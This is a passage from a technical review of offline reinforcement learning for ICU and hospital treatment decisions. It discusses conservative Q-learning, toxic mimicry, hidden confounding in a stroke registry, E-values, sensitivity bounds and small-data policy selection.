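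The table gives the average SOFA score after 96 hours for ten test patients. A lower score means less organ failure. The policies that generated the records achieved an average of 5.16.

| Method | Trained on the patient's own records (100 decisions) | Trained on ten similar patients (1,000) | Trained on 100 patients (10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 7.81 | 7.74 | 9.34 |
| CQL | 6.55 | 7.57 | 6.98 |
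| Guarded CQL | 5.82 | 7.00 | 7.06 |

The last column is the closest to hospital use, since a new patient arrives without past stays to learn from. In that column, CQL beat DQN by more than 2 points, and the extra guard made no real difference. The conservative policies also kept lactate at a safe level for longer, 84% of the time for CQL and 90% for guarded CQL, compared with 79% for DQN.

None of the offline policies matched the policies that had produced the records. Those policies were unusually hard to beat because each had been trained on the same patient it treated, which no doctor can do. The advantage of conservative learning also shrank when Wang and colleagues grouped the patients differently and trained on only 15 of them. The final scores for 15 test patients were 9.77 for DQN, 9.08 for CQL and 8.87 for guarded CQL, and these differences could be due to chance.

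Frost and Harris compared IQL and CQL with behaviour cloning on real insulin decisions from MIMIC-IV. The cloned policy predicted clinicians' choices well. Given one case where staff stopped the infusion and one where they didn't, it rated stopping as more likely in the first case 94% of the time. The equivalent figure for leaving the infusion alone was 82%, and the policy's dose predictions were off by an average of 0.61 units an hour. Frost and Harris suggest that clinicians may differ most over when to leave the infusion alone. If so, these decisions are a promising place to look for improvements, because similar patients received different care.

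The fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) estimates were close to the clinicians' actual results for the clone, and higher than both for every IQL and CQL policy. IQL scored highest when the calculation allowed for the irregular time between decisions. Every method compared has a conservative element, so the comparison can't show what conservatism contributed. It also relies entirely on FQE. FQE was reasonably accurate for these methods on virtual diabetes patients with the original timings, but those records had no hidden confounding.

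### Copying doctors' mistakes

A policy that stays close to current practice tends to repeat its faults. In the diabetes study, CQL with α = 1 was meant to improve on the doctors' decisions, but it stepped up treatment for 37.8% of the visits above target, slightly less often than the doctors did. CQL can also repeat bias. If doctors undertreated a group of patients, fuller treatment will be rare in that group's records, and CQL will lower its estimated value.

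For diabetes, part of the problem is that CQL measures support by an option's share of the records rather than by its number of records. Doctors stepped up treatment at 40.3% of the visits above target, which gave a very large number of examples. But the study divided these among 11 options, one for raising doses and ten for new drugs, so many options had a small share even when they had thousands of records. A penalty based on counts would have been small for these options. Clinical inertia is therefore a good reason to avoid a heavy penalty on options with a small share, but a weak argument against caution in general.

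Some harmful patterns are common enough in patient records to pass any check that the data contain enough similar examples. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, use the term "toxic mimicry" for policies that recommend less support when guidelines call for more. One source is comfort care, when a dying patient's family and doctors agree to stop aggressive treatment. The record then shows a rising lactate and a falling vasopressor dose. A program trained without information about the agreement can learn that very sick patients need less vasopressor.

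Ren and Liao test for this by changing a patient's recorded values and watching how the recommendation responds. They check that irrelevant noise doesn't affect the dose, that the dose moves in the direction the guidelines require, and that the response is more urgent in severe shock. Of the two models they tested, both trained on MIMIC-III, the first, a Medical Decision Transformer, lowered the vasopressor dose as lactate rose, while the second responded consistently. According to Ren and Liao, neither the error in predicting doctors' doses nor FQE can detect the first model's failure.

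The second model used CQL, but it also blocked certain actions and reweighted patients by how likely they were to receive their treatment. The result therefore doesn't show that CQL prevents toxic mimicry, and an invented example suggests that it can cause it. Suppose that 100 recorded patients have a very high lactate. Sixty are in comfort care without vasopressors, and 5% of them survive. The other 40 receive vasopressors, and half survive. A clone would most often withhold the drug. BCQ with a threshold of 0.3 allows both choices and picks the vasopressor. With CQL, the two Q-values are equal when

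$$0.05 + 0.17\,\alpha = 0.5 - 0.25\,\alpha$$

which gives α ≈ 1.08. Above that value, CQL withholds the drug because most of the recorded patients went without it.

In this example the rewards correct the policy, but only by luck. The comfort-care patients died mostly because they were already dying, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit of vasopressors. Excluding records made after a comfort-care decision would address the cause. Passing the audit shows only that a policy agrees with guidelines, and a policy that always follows them may be no better than the doctors.

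### Familiar treatments, unfamiliar patients

A policy limited to common treatments can still lead patients into states that the records don't cover. Suppose doctors give 500 mL of fluid to a third of patients at each four-hour step, regardless of what happened before. Each dose is common enough to pass BCQ's test. But a policy that gives it at all 18 steps delivers 9 litres in three days, a sequence that doctors would give to only about one patient in 387 million. Well before the end, the patient is in a state missing from the records, where both the Q-values and the model of doctors' choices are guesses.

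Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, make this objection to CQL in particular. CQL applies its penalty in recorded states, so nothing directly lowers the value of reaching an unrecorded one. Their alternative has two parts. A classifier, which they call a guardian, draws a tight boundary around the recorded combinations of state and treatment. An algorithm then looks for the best policy in a simulator fitted to the records:

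$$\max_{\pi}\; V_r^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_g^{\pi} \le \bar c_g \;\text{ and }\; V_{c_j}^{\pi} \le \bar c_j \text{ for each } j$$

$V_r^{\pi}$ is the expected total reward. The function *g* is 1 outside the boundary and 0 inside it, so $V_g^{\pi}$ is the expected number of steps outside, with later steps discounted. The other constraints limit medical dangers such as low blood pressure. Without discounting, a limit of 0.05 on $V_g^{\pi}$ means at most 5% of simulated patients ever leave the region the data cover.

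The objection is sound, but it doesn't apply to every conservative method. Jin and colleagues' lower confidence bounds already reduce the estimated value of a treatment that leads to states with few records. Yan and colleagues also overstate CQL's limits when they write that it can't improve on the clinicians it imitates, because it can still choose the better of two common treatments.

Their guardian relies on the fitted simulator to predict whether patients will leave the region, so an error in the simulator can hide a departure. Yan and colleagues estimate that on MIMIC-III sepsis records, their policy would cut mortality by 78% compared with the clinicians' decisions, from 23% to about 5%. This probably overestimates the benefit, as does the AI Clinician's implied mortality of 2%. A method that stays within the data should make such errors less likely.

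MedGym offers some independent support, although four of Yan's team also worked on it. Of the three methods trained on a patient's own records, DQN departed most from the recorded states and treatments and guarded CQL departed least. Their final SOFA scores followed the same order. With 100 training patients, however, adding the guard to CQL gave no benefit.

### Is behaviour cloning enough?

With a heavy penalty, CQL learns a policy close to the one behaviour cloning produces without a reward, Q-values or a penalty weight. A conservative method is worth using only if it improves on behaviour cloning, but neither the diabetes study nor the MedGym comparison included behaviour cloning as a baseline.

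*When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) identifies conditions under which offline reinforcement learning does better than copying the recorded decisions. One is that only a few decisions are critical and many actions are acceptable the rest of the time. Behavioral cloning gives every decision equal weight, while a method that uses rewards can learn which ones matter. The paper also found that offline reinforcement learning on imperfect but sufficiently varied data can beat behavioral cloning on expert data, especially in long tasks. Its experiments used robots, mazes and video games.

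Intensive care seems to fit this description. Stays are long, doctors differ in how they treat patients, and the exact dose of fluid probably matters little on many days. But the theory assumes that the records describe states, actions and rewards correctly. Cloning did far better than CQL on Xu and colleagues' small, corrupted robot datasets. IQL and CQL, however, did better than the simulated clinician on virtual diabetes patients with accurate records, which a clone of that clinician can't be expected to do. The case for going beyond cloning is therefore stronger when the records are better.

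A hospital can compare the conservative policy with the clone by listing the decisions on which they disagree. Any improvement must come from those decisions, and clinicians can review them. If there are only a few, each supported by only a handful of records, the clone is the more sensible choice.

### Good policies from wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that, on many standard benchmark datasets, conservative methods learned good, safe policies even when every reward was zero or had its sign reversed.

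This happens because pessimism itself acts as a goal. If all rewards are set to zero in the earlier example, with 400 patients on A and 4 on B, a penalty of 0.5/√*n* gives A a score of −0.025 and B a score of −0.25. The policy therefore picks A without any information about who survived. Over a sequence of decisions, it avoids actions that lead to situations with few records. In many robot datasets a fall ends the recording, so a policy that keeps to situations with plentiful data also avoids falling.

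Conservative learning is useful in medicine, where rewards are often wrong. A method that stays close to the doctors' choices will do less damage when the reward is wrong than one that only maximizes it.

The same property makes a good result harder to interpret. A policy may perform well because the doctors did, even if the reward contributed nothing, and then a better reward won't improve it much. The protection also depends on data in which staying close to the records leads to a good outcome, which is less true of hospital records. The AI Clinician's training set included about 3,100 deaths, so it contains many examples of the states and treatments that precede death, and a short record can mean either a quick recovery or an early death.

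Researchers can check how much the reward affects a policy by retraining it with the same method and all rewards set to zero. If the recommendations hardly change, the policy is mostly imitating the treatments in the records, whatever its estimated value.

### Which failures does caution prevent?

The evidence supports conservative learning when the danger is that a policy will recommend a treatment few or no similar patients received. Ordinary Q-learning tends to overrate such treatments, and results from the grid, the warfarin Q-values, the diabetes safety rules and the virtual sepsis patients all suggest that BCQ or CQL reduces this error. A conservative method is therefore a much better default than DQN or DDQN for a hospital with a small dataset. However, this evidence is about avoiding bad choices, and none of these studies showed that a conservative policy improved outcomes for real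 patients.

Conservative learning helps little when many records support the wrong conclusion. Clinical inertia, comfort care, confounding by severity and badly binned times can make a poor choice look well supported, and a stronger penalty may then push the policy towards it. Methods that restrict only the treatments can also produce policies that lead patients into states the records don't cover. Fixing these problems requires better records, a more complete description of the patient, or checks by clinicians, and adjusting α can't replace any of these.

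## Would a larger dataset solve the problem?

A larger dataset would solve only part of the problem. More patients reduce random error but not bias, including confounding. Inoue, Sakamaki and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, warn that large studies can therefore give "precisely inaccurate" estimates.

### A useless drug that seems to save lives

Suppose a drug has no effect, but doctors hesitate to give it to patients who look frail. Nobody records frailty, so all 3,000 patients in this invented example look the same in the data.

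| Patients | Given the drug | Survived | Not given the drug | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 500 | 450 (90%) |
| Frail | 500 | 300 (60%) | 1,000 | 600 (60%) |
| All | 1,500 | 1,200 (80%) | 1,500 | 1,050 (70%) |

The drug makes no difference in either group, but a researcher sees only the bottom row, where it seems to save 10 more of every 100 patients. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) describes how selecting patients by their treatment also changes the mix of hidden characteristics. Here two-thirds of the treated patients are robust, compared with one-third of the untreated patients, which makes the drug look effective.

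The 95% confidence interval for the benefit runs from 6.9 to 13.1 percentage points with 3,000 patients, and from 9.7 to 10.3 with 300,000. The true benefit is zero, so the larger dataset only narrows the interval around a wrong estimate. Adding a frailty score to the original 3,000 records would help more than adding another 297,000 patients without one.

If doctors favoured the drug for frail patients instead, as they do with most intensive treatments, the same useless drug would seem to kill 10 in every 100.

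Real records have many gaps of this kind. In *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) point out that clinicians act on what they see and on conversations with patients, which rarely enter the record as data. An emergency physician told them that undiagnosed heart failure can delay the diagnosis of sepsis and therefore antibiotics. Online learning avoids the problem because the program assigns the treatments itself. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a program that learns from passive observations may not have this control.

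Conservative learning doesn't help here either, because both choices have plenty of records. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) makes the same point about conservative Q-learning (CQL).

The bottom row of the table could mean either that the drug saves lives and there is no hidden frailty, or that the drug is useless. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (Pace, Yèche and colleagues, 2023) splits the uncertainty in a Q-value into three parts: chance in the outcomes, error from limited data, and variation across explanations that fit the records equally well. The paper calls the last part delphic uncertainty, and it remains even with infinite data.

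Pace and colleagues train several models, each with its own version of the hidden factor, and subtract a penalty from CQL's learning target in proportion to the variance of the models' Q-values. They report better results on a sepsis benchmark and on health records. The penalty covers only the versions of the hidden factor that the models happen to find, so agreement among the models doesn't prove that there is no confounding.

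### The bias can grow with every decision

A hidden factor does more damage when it influences a whole sequence of decisions. In an example from Namkoong and colleagues, half the patients will do well and half will do badly, regardless of treatment. At each step, doctors have a 59% chance of treating a patient who will do well and a 41% chance of treating one who will do badly.

Every policy has a true success rate of 50%. But importance sampling evaluates a policy of always treating using only the patients whose doctors treated them at every step. The longer the stay, the larger the share of these patients who come from the first group. Even with unlimited data, the estimated success rate is 59% after one decision, 85% after five and 99% after 14, while the estimate for a policy of never treating falls to 1%.

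Results from a real hospital would probably be better than this, because patients with a poor outlook usually have worse vital signs, so the recorded state would capture part of the hidden factor. Even so, a modest preference at each step can produce a very large bias over a hospital stay.

### A gain that disappeared in 44,894 stroke patients

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, an August 2026 paper by Kihun Rhee of the medical AI company JLK, uses a registry of 129,033 stroke patients from 20 South Korean hospitals. Rhee kept the 44,894 who were admitted after a 2018 guideline change and had a known outcome at three months. The policies chose among six combinations of clot-preventing drugs and statins, once in the acute phase and once at discharge.

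Rhee first compared five families of algorithms (CQL, BCQ, IQL, a Decision Transformer and behaviour cloning) on the same reward, and none showed an improvement over the doctors. The study used 14 rewards. Rhee tested only CQL on the main ones, which scored patients on the modified Rankin Scale, a measure of disability from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

With a standard reward, FQE estimated that the CQL policy scored 0.0069 higher than the doctors (p = 0.048). Adding a penalty for patients who got worse in the first 72 hours raised the estimated gain to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). One point of disability is worth 0.167 on this scale, so the larger gain is about 0.06 of a point, though many papers would still have reported it as a highly significant improvement.

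The size of the registry did little to improve the other estimates of value. The effective sample size was only 0.21% of the patients, largely because the policy often chose anticoagulants alone, which doctors had prescribed to 2.5% of patients. At that percentage, all 129,033 patients would give an effective sample size of about 270. The algorithms' learned Q-values were 5 to 131 times the FQE estimates over about 450 training runs.

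Rhee suspected that the reward mostly measured how ill patients were on arrival. To test this, Rhee used a model to predict each patient's disability from their baseline characteristics, then changed the reward to score only the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. A patient with a predicted score of 4 who ends at 3 now receives a reward of +0.17 instead of −0.5.

With a perfect evaluation, this change would make no difference to the gain. Both policies start with the same patients, so subtracting the average baseline prediction *b* lowers both values equally:

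$$(V_{\text{policy}} - b) - (V_{\text{doctors}} - b) = V_{\text{policy}} - V_{\text{doctors}}$$

The gain shrank to 0.0025 (p = 0.291) when Rhee removed baseline prognosis from both the outcome and the penalty. The original estimate therefore probably reflected differences in severity rather than effects of treatment, a bias Rhee calls reward-embedded confounding.

The same pattern appeared one year after the stroke. Among 35,744 patients, a gain of 0.0133 (p = 0.001) became a loss of 0.0004 (p = 0.843). These are mostly the same patients as in the earlier result, so this extends the finding to a later outcome but not to other hospitals.

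### The two-by-two experiment

Rhee removed prognosis from the outcome and, separately, from the early-worsening penalty to find the source of the apparent gain. This table also includes the results without any penalty.

| Early-worsening penalty | Original three-month outcome | Prognosis removed from outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.0069 | +0.0033 |
| Original | +0.0101 | −0.0065 |
| Prognosis removed | Not reported | +0.0025 |

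Correcting the outcome alone turned a gain of 0.0101 into a loss of 0.0065. Correcting the penalty as well raised the estimate by 0.0090, to a gain of 0.0025, but this rise could be due to chance (p = 0.279). The paper attributes 218.6% of the net change to the outcome because the initial drop was more than twice as large as the net change.

The change in sign is more informative than the percentage. The 95% confidence interval for the half-corrected estimate lies entirely below zero, so FQE estimated the policy to be significantly better than doctors with one reward and significantly worse with another. This is a good reason to distrust the original gain, and it suggests that FQE was sensitive to the reward in ways that confounding may not fully explain.

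### Did the correction remove a real benefit?

The correction may have removed some of the treatment effect. Doctors' choices are partly predictable from baseline characteristics, so a model that predicts outcomes from those characteristics can absorb part of the treatment effect. When Rhee added known effects to artificial outcomes, only 74% to 77% of their size remained in the corrected data. A separate calculation put the loss at up to 27%. Allowing for a 27% loss, the estimate with only the outcome corrected rises from 0.0033 to 0.0045, which is still tiny.

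Rhee also argues that a 27% loss would have reduced the standard gain of 0.0069 only to 0.0050, so the rest of the fall to 0.0033 must be due to confounding. This argument is weak because the confidence interval around 0.0033 runs from −0.001 to 0.008, which includes 0.0050. The one-year result, where the whole gain vanished, is better evidence of confounding.

Other details also complicate the comparison. The original reward included an extra penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery, but the corrected reward had neither. Rhee also seems to have trained a separate policy for each reward, so the estimates describe different policies. The paper is unclear about whether the prediction model used severity scores from discharge. If it did, the correction would have subtracted any improvement that treatment had already produced in hospital.

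The study also provides little evidence about long sequences of decisions, because it had two steps and 98.3% of the state variables hardly changed between them. The one clinical measurement that did change, a stroke severity score at 24 hours, was missing for about 80% of patients. The doctors already gave anticoagulants to more than 80% of the patients with an irregular heartbeat, so a learned policy had limited room to improve on their decisions.

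Rhee turned the analysis into a six-step checklist for other studies:

| Check | Result in the stroke study |
|---|---|
| Report FQE, and don't rely on learned Q-values if they are at least twice as high | 5 to 131 times as high |
| Effective sample size of at least 10% of patients | 0.21% |
| Calculate an E-value for hidden confounding | 18.37 |
| Remove baseline prognosis from the reward | Gain fell to 0.0025 |
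| Repeat the analysis without reinforcement learning | Estimated benefit of statins fell by 75% |
| Check whether subgroup findings survive the correction | A pattern across hospitals vanished; one by stroke severity remained |

The fifth step produced a clear example of confounding. Among patients with an irregular heartbeat, the rate of recurrent stroke was 1.0 percentage point higher in those who received anticoagulants (p = 0.019), even after statistical adjustment, although anticoagulants prevent such strokes. Rhee attributes the result to the treated patients' more severe strokes and to the small comparison group of 527 patients.

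Three widely cited papers, including the one on the AI Clinician, did not report FQE and so did not meet the checklist's first step. The checklist is sensible, but one author derived it from one registry and nobody has validated it elsewhere. The 10% threshold is also questionable, because precision depends on the effective number of patients, not their share. Ten percent of 500 patients is 50, which is too few for most purposes.

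### What an E-value can and can't detect

An E-value is the minimum strength of association that a hidden factor would need with both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is

$$E = \text{RR} + \sqrt{\text{RR}\,(\text{RR}-1)}$$

In the example of the useless drug, 30% of untreated patients died and 20% of treated ones, so the risk ratio is 1.5 and the E-value is 2.37. A hidden factor with risk ratios of 2.37 for both treatment and death could produce the whole apparent effect, as could one with a weaker link to treatment and a sufficiently stronger link to death. Frailty is strong enough to do so, because it is twice as common among the untreated patients and makes death four times as likely.

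Critics object that the E-value only restates the risk ratio. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) partly agrees, but defends the E-value because it has a clear meaning, which is that at least one of the two associations must be that strong.

The stroke policy's gain disappeared despite its very high E-value of 18.37. According to Rhee, E-values concern factors missing from the records, whereas stroke severity was in the records and biased the result through the reward. A high E-value does not protect against poor use of recorded variables.

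However, Rhee obtained the risk ratio behind the E-value of 18.37 by dividing the gain by its standard error and taking the exponential, and acknowledges that this is unconventional. The usual conversion, which *Stable Marital Histories Predict Happiness and Health Across Educational Groups* uses, is RR ≈ exp(0.91*d*), where *d* is the effect divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. Disability scores in the registry have a standard deviation of 1.7 points, or 0.28 on the reward scale, which gives a *d* of about 0.036 and an E-value of about 1.2.

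An E-value of 1.2 means that very weak confounding could explain the gain, so the usual calculation would have revealed the problem at the start. Rhee's version also rises as the estimate becomes more precise. If a hundred times as many patients cut the standard error to a tenth, Rhee's E-value would be about 11 billion, but the bias would be the same.

### Putting limits on hidden confounding

Researchers use sensitivity models to calculate how far a policy's value could fall if hidden factors influenced doctors' choices by a stated amount. Namkoong and colleagues express that amount as Γ, the largest factor by which hidden differences can make the odds of treatment differ between two patients with identical records. In the drug example, the odds are 2 to 1 for robust patients and 1 to 2 for frail ones, so Γ is 4.

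They tested this in a sepsis simulator with two policies that differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the start. Hidden factors affected only that first decision. A simple lower bound, which divides the contribution of every good outcome by Γ, could no longer separate the policies once Γ reached 1.75. Their tighter bound separated them up to a Γ of 5.6.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that only one decision is confounded. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, when hidden factors can affect every decision, the bounds stop being informative at a Γ of about 1.5. The assumption may be plausible for antibiotics given on arrival, if staff follow protocols afterwards. It is much less plausible for vasopressors, which doctors adjust throughout the stay.

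Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders*, allow confounding at every step and also learn a policy. Their limit, Λ, compares the odds of treatment given the hidden factor with the odds given the record alone. For the drug, the odds given the record are 1 to 1, so Λ is 2. The worst-case value of a treatment is then

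$$\alpha \times (\text{average outcome}) + (1-\alpha) \times \left(\text{average of the worst } \tfrac{1}{1+\Lambda} \text{ of outcomes}\right)$$

where $\alpha = \pi_b + (1-\pi_b)/\Lambda$ and $\pi_b$ is the recorded probability of the treatment. With $\pi_b = 0.5$ and Λ = 2, α is 0.75, and the second average covers the worst third of outcomes.

Of the patients who received the drug, 80% survived, and survival in the worst third of outcomes is 40%. The worst-case survival rate with the drug is therefore 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%. The same reasoning gives a best-case rate of 77.5% without the drug. The two ranges overlap, so at Λ = 2 we can't conclude from the records that the drug works. The overlap begins at Λ = 1.5, and more patients would not change that threshold.

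Robust fitted Q-iteration repeats this calculation from the last decision back to the first, using the reward plus the best worst-case value at the next step as the outcome. It then picks the treatment with the highest worst case. In the example, it still picks the useless drug, whose worst case is 70%, compared with 55% without the drug. The method therefore can't identify the better treatment, though it can stop a researcher from claiming too much.

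Bruns-Smith and Zhou applied it to sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, with a reward of +1 for leaving hospital and −1 for death. The ordinary policy had a strongly positive value for most patients. At Λ = 2, its worst-case average value was slightly below zero, so it might do more harm than good. The robust policy's average stayed positive at Λ = 2, but at Λ = 3 its values were mostly negative.

Some of this pessimism is probably model error, because even under the robust policy nearly 1,000 starting states had values at or below −1, the score for certain death. The robust policy also wasn't cautious in the usual sense, since between Λ = 1 and Λ = 2.5 it left many more patients untreated and the number receiving both fluids and vasopressors rose more than tenfold.

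The method assumes that hidden factors are memoryless, meaning that the factor at one step depends on earlier steps only through the recorded state. Frailty lasts for the whole stay, so it would usually break this assumption. Researchers can partly check the assumption by testing whether the recorded states satisfy the Markov assumption.

Researchers cannot determine the right value of Λ from any dataset, so they often choose one by comparison with recorded variables. For example, if smoking corresponds to a Λ of 1.5 and clinicians doubt that anything twice as influential is missing, they might choose 3. At that value, the sepsis records would support very few conclusions.

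### Details lost before the data are released

Sometimes the hospital did record the important detail, but the published dataset leaves it out. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, proved when this matters. Suppose a release merges several patient histories *h* into one record. It still determines a policy's value, whatever the outcomes, only if the ratio

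$$\frac{\pi(a \mid h)}{\pi_b(a \mid h)}$$

is the same for all the merged histories, for every treatment *a* that the policy might use. If the ratio differs, no number of additional patients can make up for the loss.

For example, suppose a hospital gave a drug to a random half of patients with lactate above 2, and the exact lactate level was removed from the data before release. A new policy would give the drug only to patients with lactate above 4, who make up half of those above 2. In the released data, 80% of the patients who got the drug survived, as did 80% of those who didn't.

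The drug may do nothing, in which case survival under the new policy is 80%. Or it may raise survival from 60% to 100% in patients above 4 and lower it from 100% to 60% in patients below, in which case survival under the policy is 100%. If these effects are reversed, it is 60%. All three possibilities produce the same released data, even though treatment was random and there was no hidden confounding.

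Lee and colleagues ran their main tests on video recommendations but also examined HeartSteps, a study of an app that encourages walking. A later version of the app used a threshold of 150 steps in the previous 40 minutes. When the minute-by-minute counts were grouped into 5-minute bins, it was unclear at 6.4% to 6.9% of 6,590 time points whether people were below the threshold. With 30-minute bins, it was unclear at 33% to 51% of them, depending on where the bins started.

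Adding back a single number, the 40-minute total, resolved every case. The four-hour windows in sepsis datasets can hide similar details, and another million stays in the same format would not recover them. The hospital's original records often still contain these details, so a new release with one more variable may be more useful than one with more stays.

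## What else can be done when the dataset is small?

A hospital with 1,000 suitable patients often can't find another 10,000. Researchers can still use the available records more efficiently, settle for a policy that makes fewer decisions, or fill the gaps with assumptions and outside knowledge. Any of these options can lead to a worse policy if its assumptions are wrong.

### Splitting the data many times

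Researchers usually train candidate policies on one part of the records and use the rest to choose among them. In a small dataset, the choice depends heavily on which patients end up in each part. *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data* (Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, 2022) proposes a procedure called Split-Select-Retrain to reduce this dependence. In this procedure, each candidate is a learning algorithm with particular settings, such as BCQ with a threshold of 0.3.

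The procedure divides the patients at random into two halves, trains every candidate on one half, and estimates the value of the resulting policies on the other half by off-policy evaluation. It repeats this for *K* random splits and picks the candidate with the best average:

$$A^{*} = \arg\max_{A} \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat V\big(A(\text{train}_k);\, \text{valid}_k\big)$$

Finally, it retrains that candidate on all the patients.

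Nie and colleagues prove with an artificial example that a single split can fail badly. A program makes six moves along a row of six squares, and only one of the 64 possible sequences of moves earns a large reward. The records contain 200 random runs, of which about three earn it. One candidate plans far enough ahead to learn the winning sequence, while the others settle for a small reward near the start. The far-sighted candidate needs a winning run in the training half, and the evaluation needs another in the validation half. The probability that all three land in the same half is

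$$2 \times \frac{100}{200} \times \frac{99}{199} \times \frac{98}{198} \approx 0.246$$

In that case the procedure picks a short-sighted candidate and loses most of the possible reward. With repeated splits, the procedure picks the far-sighted candidate whenever at least half of the splits are good. The chance of this is at least 90% with five splits and approaches 100% as the number of splits grows.

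The proof assumes that the dataset contains three winning runs. If it contained only one, no split could put it in both halves. About 18% of datasets with 200 random runs would have one winning run or none.

The next table gives the true scores of the chosen policies in a sepsis simulator, after retraining on all the patients. In the 1,000-patient test, the policies had access to only part of the patient's state. Cross-validation divides the patients into equal groups and uses each group once for validation.

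| Method of choosing | 200 patients | 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation, 2 groups | −10.26 | 0.74 |
| Cross-validation, 5 groups | −20.32 | −1.92 |
| Split-Select-Retrain, 2 splits | −13.01 | 2.40 |
| Split-Select-Retrain, 5 splits | −7.85 | 6.75 |
| Best candidate | −1.94 | 7.86 |

Five-group cross-validation did badly because each validation group held only a fifth of the patients, too few for weighted importance sampling. Split-Select-Retrain keeps half the patients for validation no matter how many splits it makes. Its advantage over a single split was smaller with 5,000 patients but didn't disappear.

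The procedure takes a lot of computing. With 540 candidates and five splits, the 1,000-patient test required 2,700 training runs. The procedure also can't correct a biased estimator. If confounding makes one candidate look better than it is, it will probably do so in every split, and averaging will only make the wrong choice more consistent. Because the final policy learns from every patient, none are left to estimate its value.

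### A diuretic policy that often defers to doctors

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, avoided that last problem by setting aside a year of patients for testing. Their pipeline, PROP-RL, learned when to give loop diuretics, which make the kidneys excrete more salt and water, to patients who came through the emergency department of a Michigan hospital and needed oxygen. They trained it on 29,765 stays from 2015–2018 and tested it on 6,805 from 2019.

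The policy makes one yes-or-no decision a day for up to eight days. Its 60 patient states give 120 state-treatment pairs to compare, against 18,750 for the AI Clinician. The team applied Split-Select-Retrain with ten splits and treated the state definition as another setting to choose. They also limited the policy to treatments with reasonable support in the data.

The policy left the decision to doctors in 36 of the 60 states, where the choice of treatment seemed to make little difference to the outcome. In another 22, it recommended what doctors usually did. In the remaining two, it always recommended a diuretic, although doctors had given one only about a third of the time.

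Deferral makes a policy much easier to evaluate, because every deferred decision has an importance ratio of 1. Suppose doctors would agree with a policy 70% of the time at each of eight decisions. Their treatment would match the policy throughout for only 6% of patients, but for 49% if the policy deferred on six of the eight decisions. PROP-RL's effective sample size (ESS) was 3,168 on the 6,805 test stays. Without deferral, no candidate policy reached the team's minimum ESS of 10% of the validation patients.

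Estimated mortality on the test set fell from 6.2% to 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval for the reduction of −0.03 to 1.05 percentage points. Among the 2,152 stays that included one of the two disputed states, it fell from 3.8% to 2.2%. That is about 34 fewer deaths, or 0.5 points across the whole test set, so nearly all of the estimated benefit comes from those two states.

That makes the policy easy for clinicians to review, but the estimate is based on only about 82 deaths. Patients in both states also tended to have mild kidney impairment, which Lee and colleagues think may explain why doctors held back on diuretics. If doctors gave diuretics mainly to the patients whose kidneys were working best, the drugs would look more useful than they are.

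The team also tested simpler versions of the pipeline. With one split and one definition of the states, the worst policy had an estimated mortality of 7.5%, higher than the doctors'. Using several splits or several definitions reduced the worst case to between 6.0% and 6.2%, and using both reduced it to 5.7%. The comparison probably favors the full pipeline, because the full pipeline produces a single policy, while each simpler version produces several and is judged only by the worst.

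Deferral has a weakness when some states have few records. Suppose two treatments both save 90% of patients, and a policy defers unless their estimated survival rates differ by more than 3 points. Chance alone produces a larger difference 79% of the time with 20 patients on each treatment, but only about 0.2% of the time with 2,000 on each. A fixed threshold therefore makes the policy most likely to recommend a treatment, rather than defer, where it has the least evidence. This risk was smaller for PROP-RL, whose states averaged about 3,800 recorded days each.

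Deferring also leaves current practice in place, including any mistake that nearly all doctors make.

### Advising only where doctors differ

Another way to find the decisions worth advising on is to look for similar patients whose doctors treated them differently. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) did this for low blood pressure in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, using 15,653 stays from MIMIC-III. The choices were fluids, vasopressors, both or neither.

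They measured the similarity of two patients *x* and *x′* with

$$k(x,x') = \exp\left(-\lVert w \odot x - w \odot x' \rVert^2\right)$$

where *w* gives each variable a weight and ⊙ multiplies the two lists item by item. They learned the weights by predicting doctors' choices, so a variable counts for more if doctors seem to act on it. A moment in a patient's stay became a decision point if at least two treatments had each been given to 20 or more very similar patients. Clustering these points reduced 102,844 recorded time points to 19 "decision regions". Everywhere else, the policy follows usual practice.

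During clustering, the team split any region to which patients quickly returned after more than 20% of visits. Otherwise, the learning algorithm could treat this loop as a way to postpone death indefinitely.

Policies learned with three different rewards had an ESS between 705 and 785, on a scale where current practice scores 1,000. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier attempts on the same data reached a few hundred at most. The ESS improved partly because the method counts an unbroken period in one region as a single decision, so each stay has fewer decisions.

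With only 19 regions, clinicians could check every recommendation. Some made sense, such as leaving borderline low blood pressure untreated when other readings were normal, but others did not. In the two regions with the lowest blood pressure, two of the three policies recommended no treatment, much like the sepsis policies that gave minimal treatment to the sickest patients. In two other regions, the policies favoured both fluids and vasopressors for patients who had already received high doses of vasopressors.

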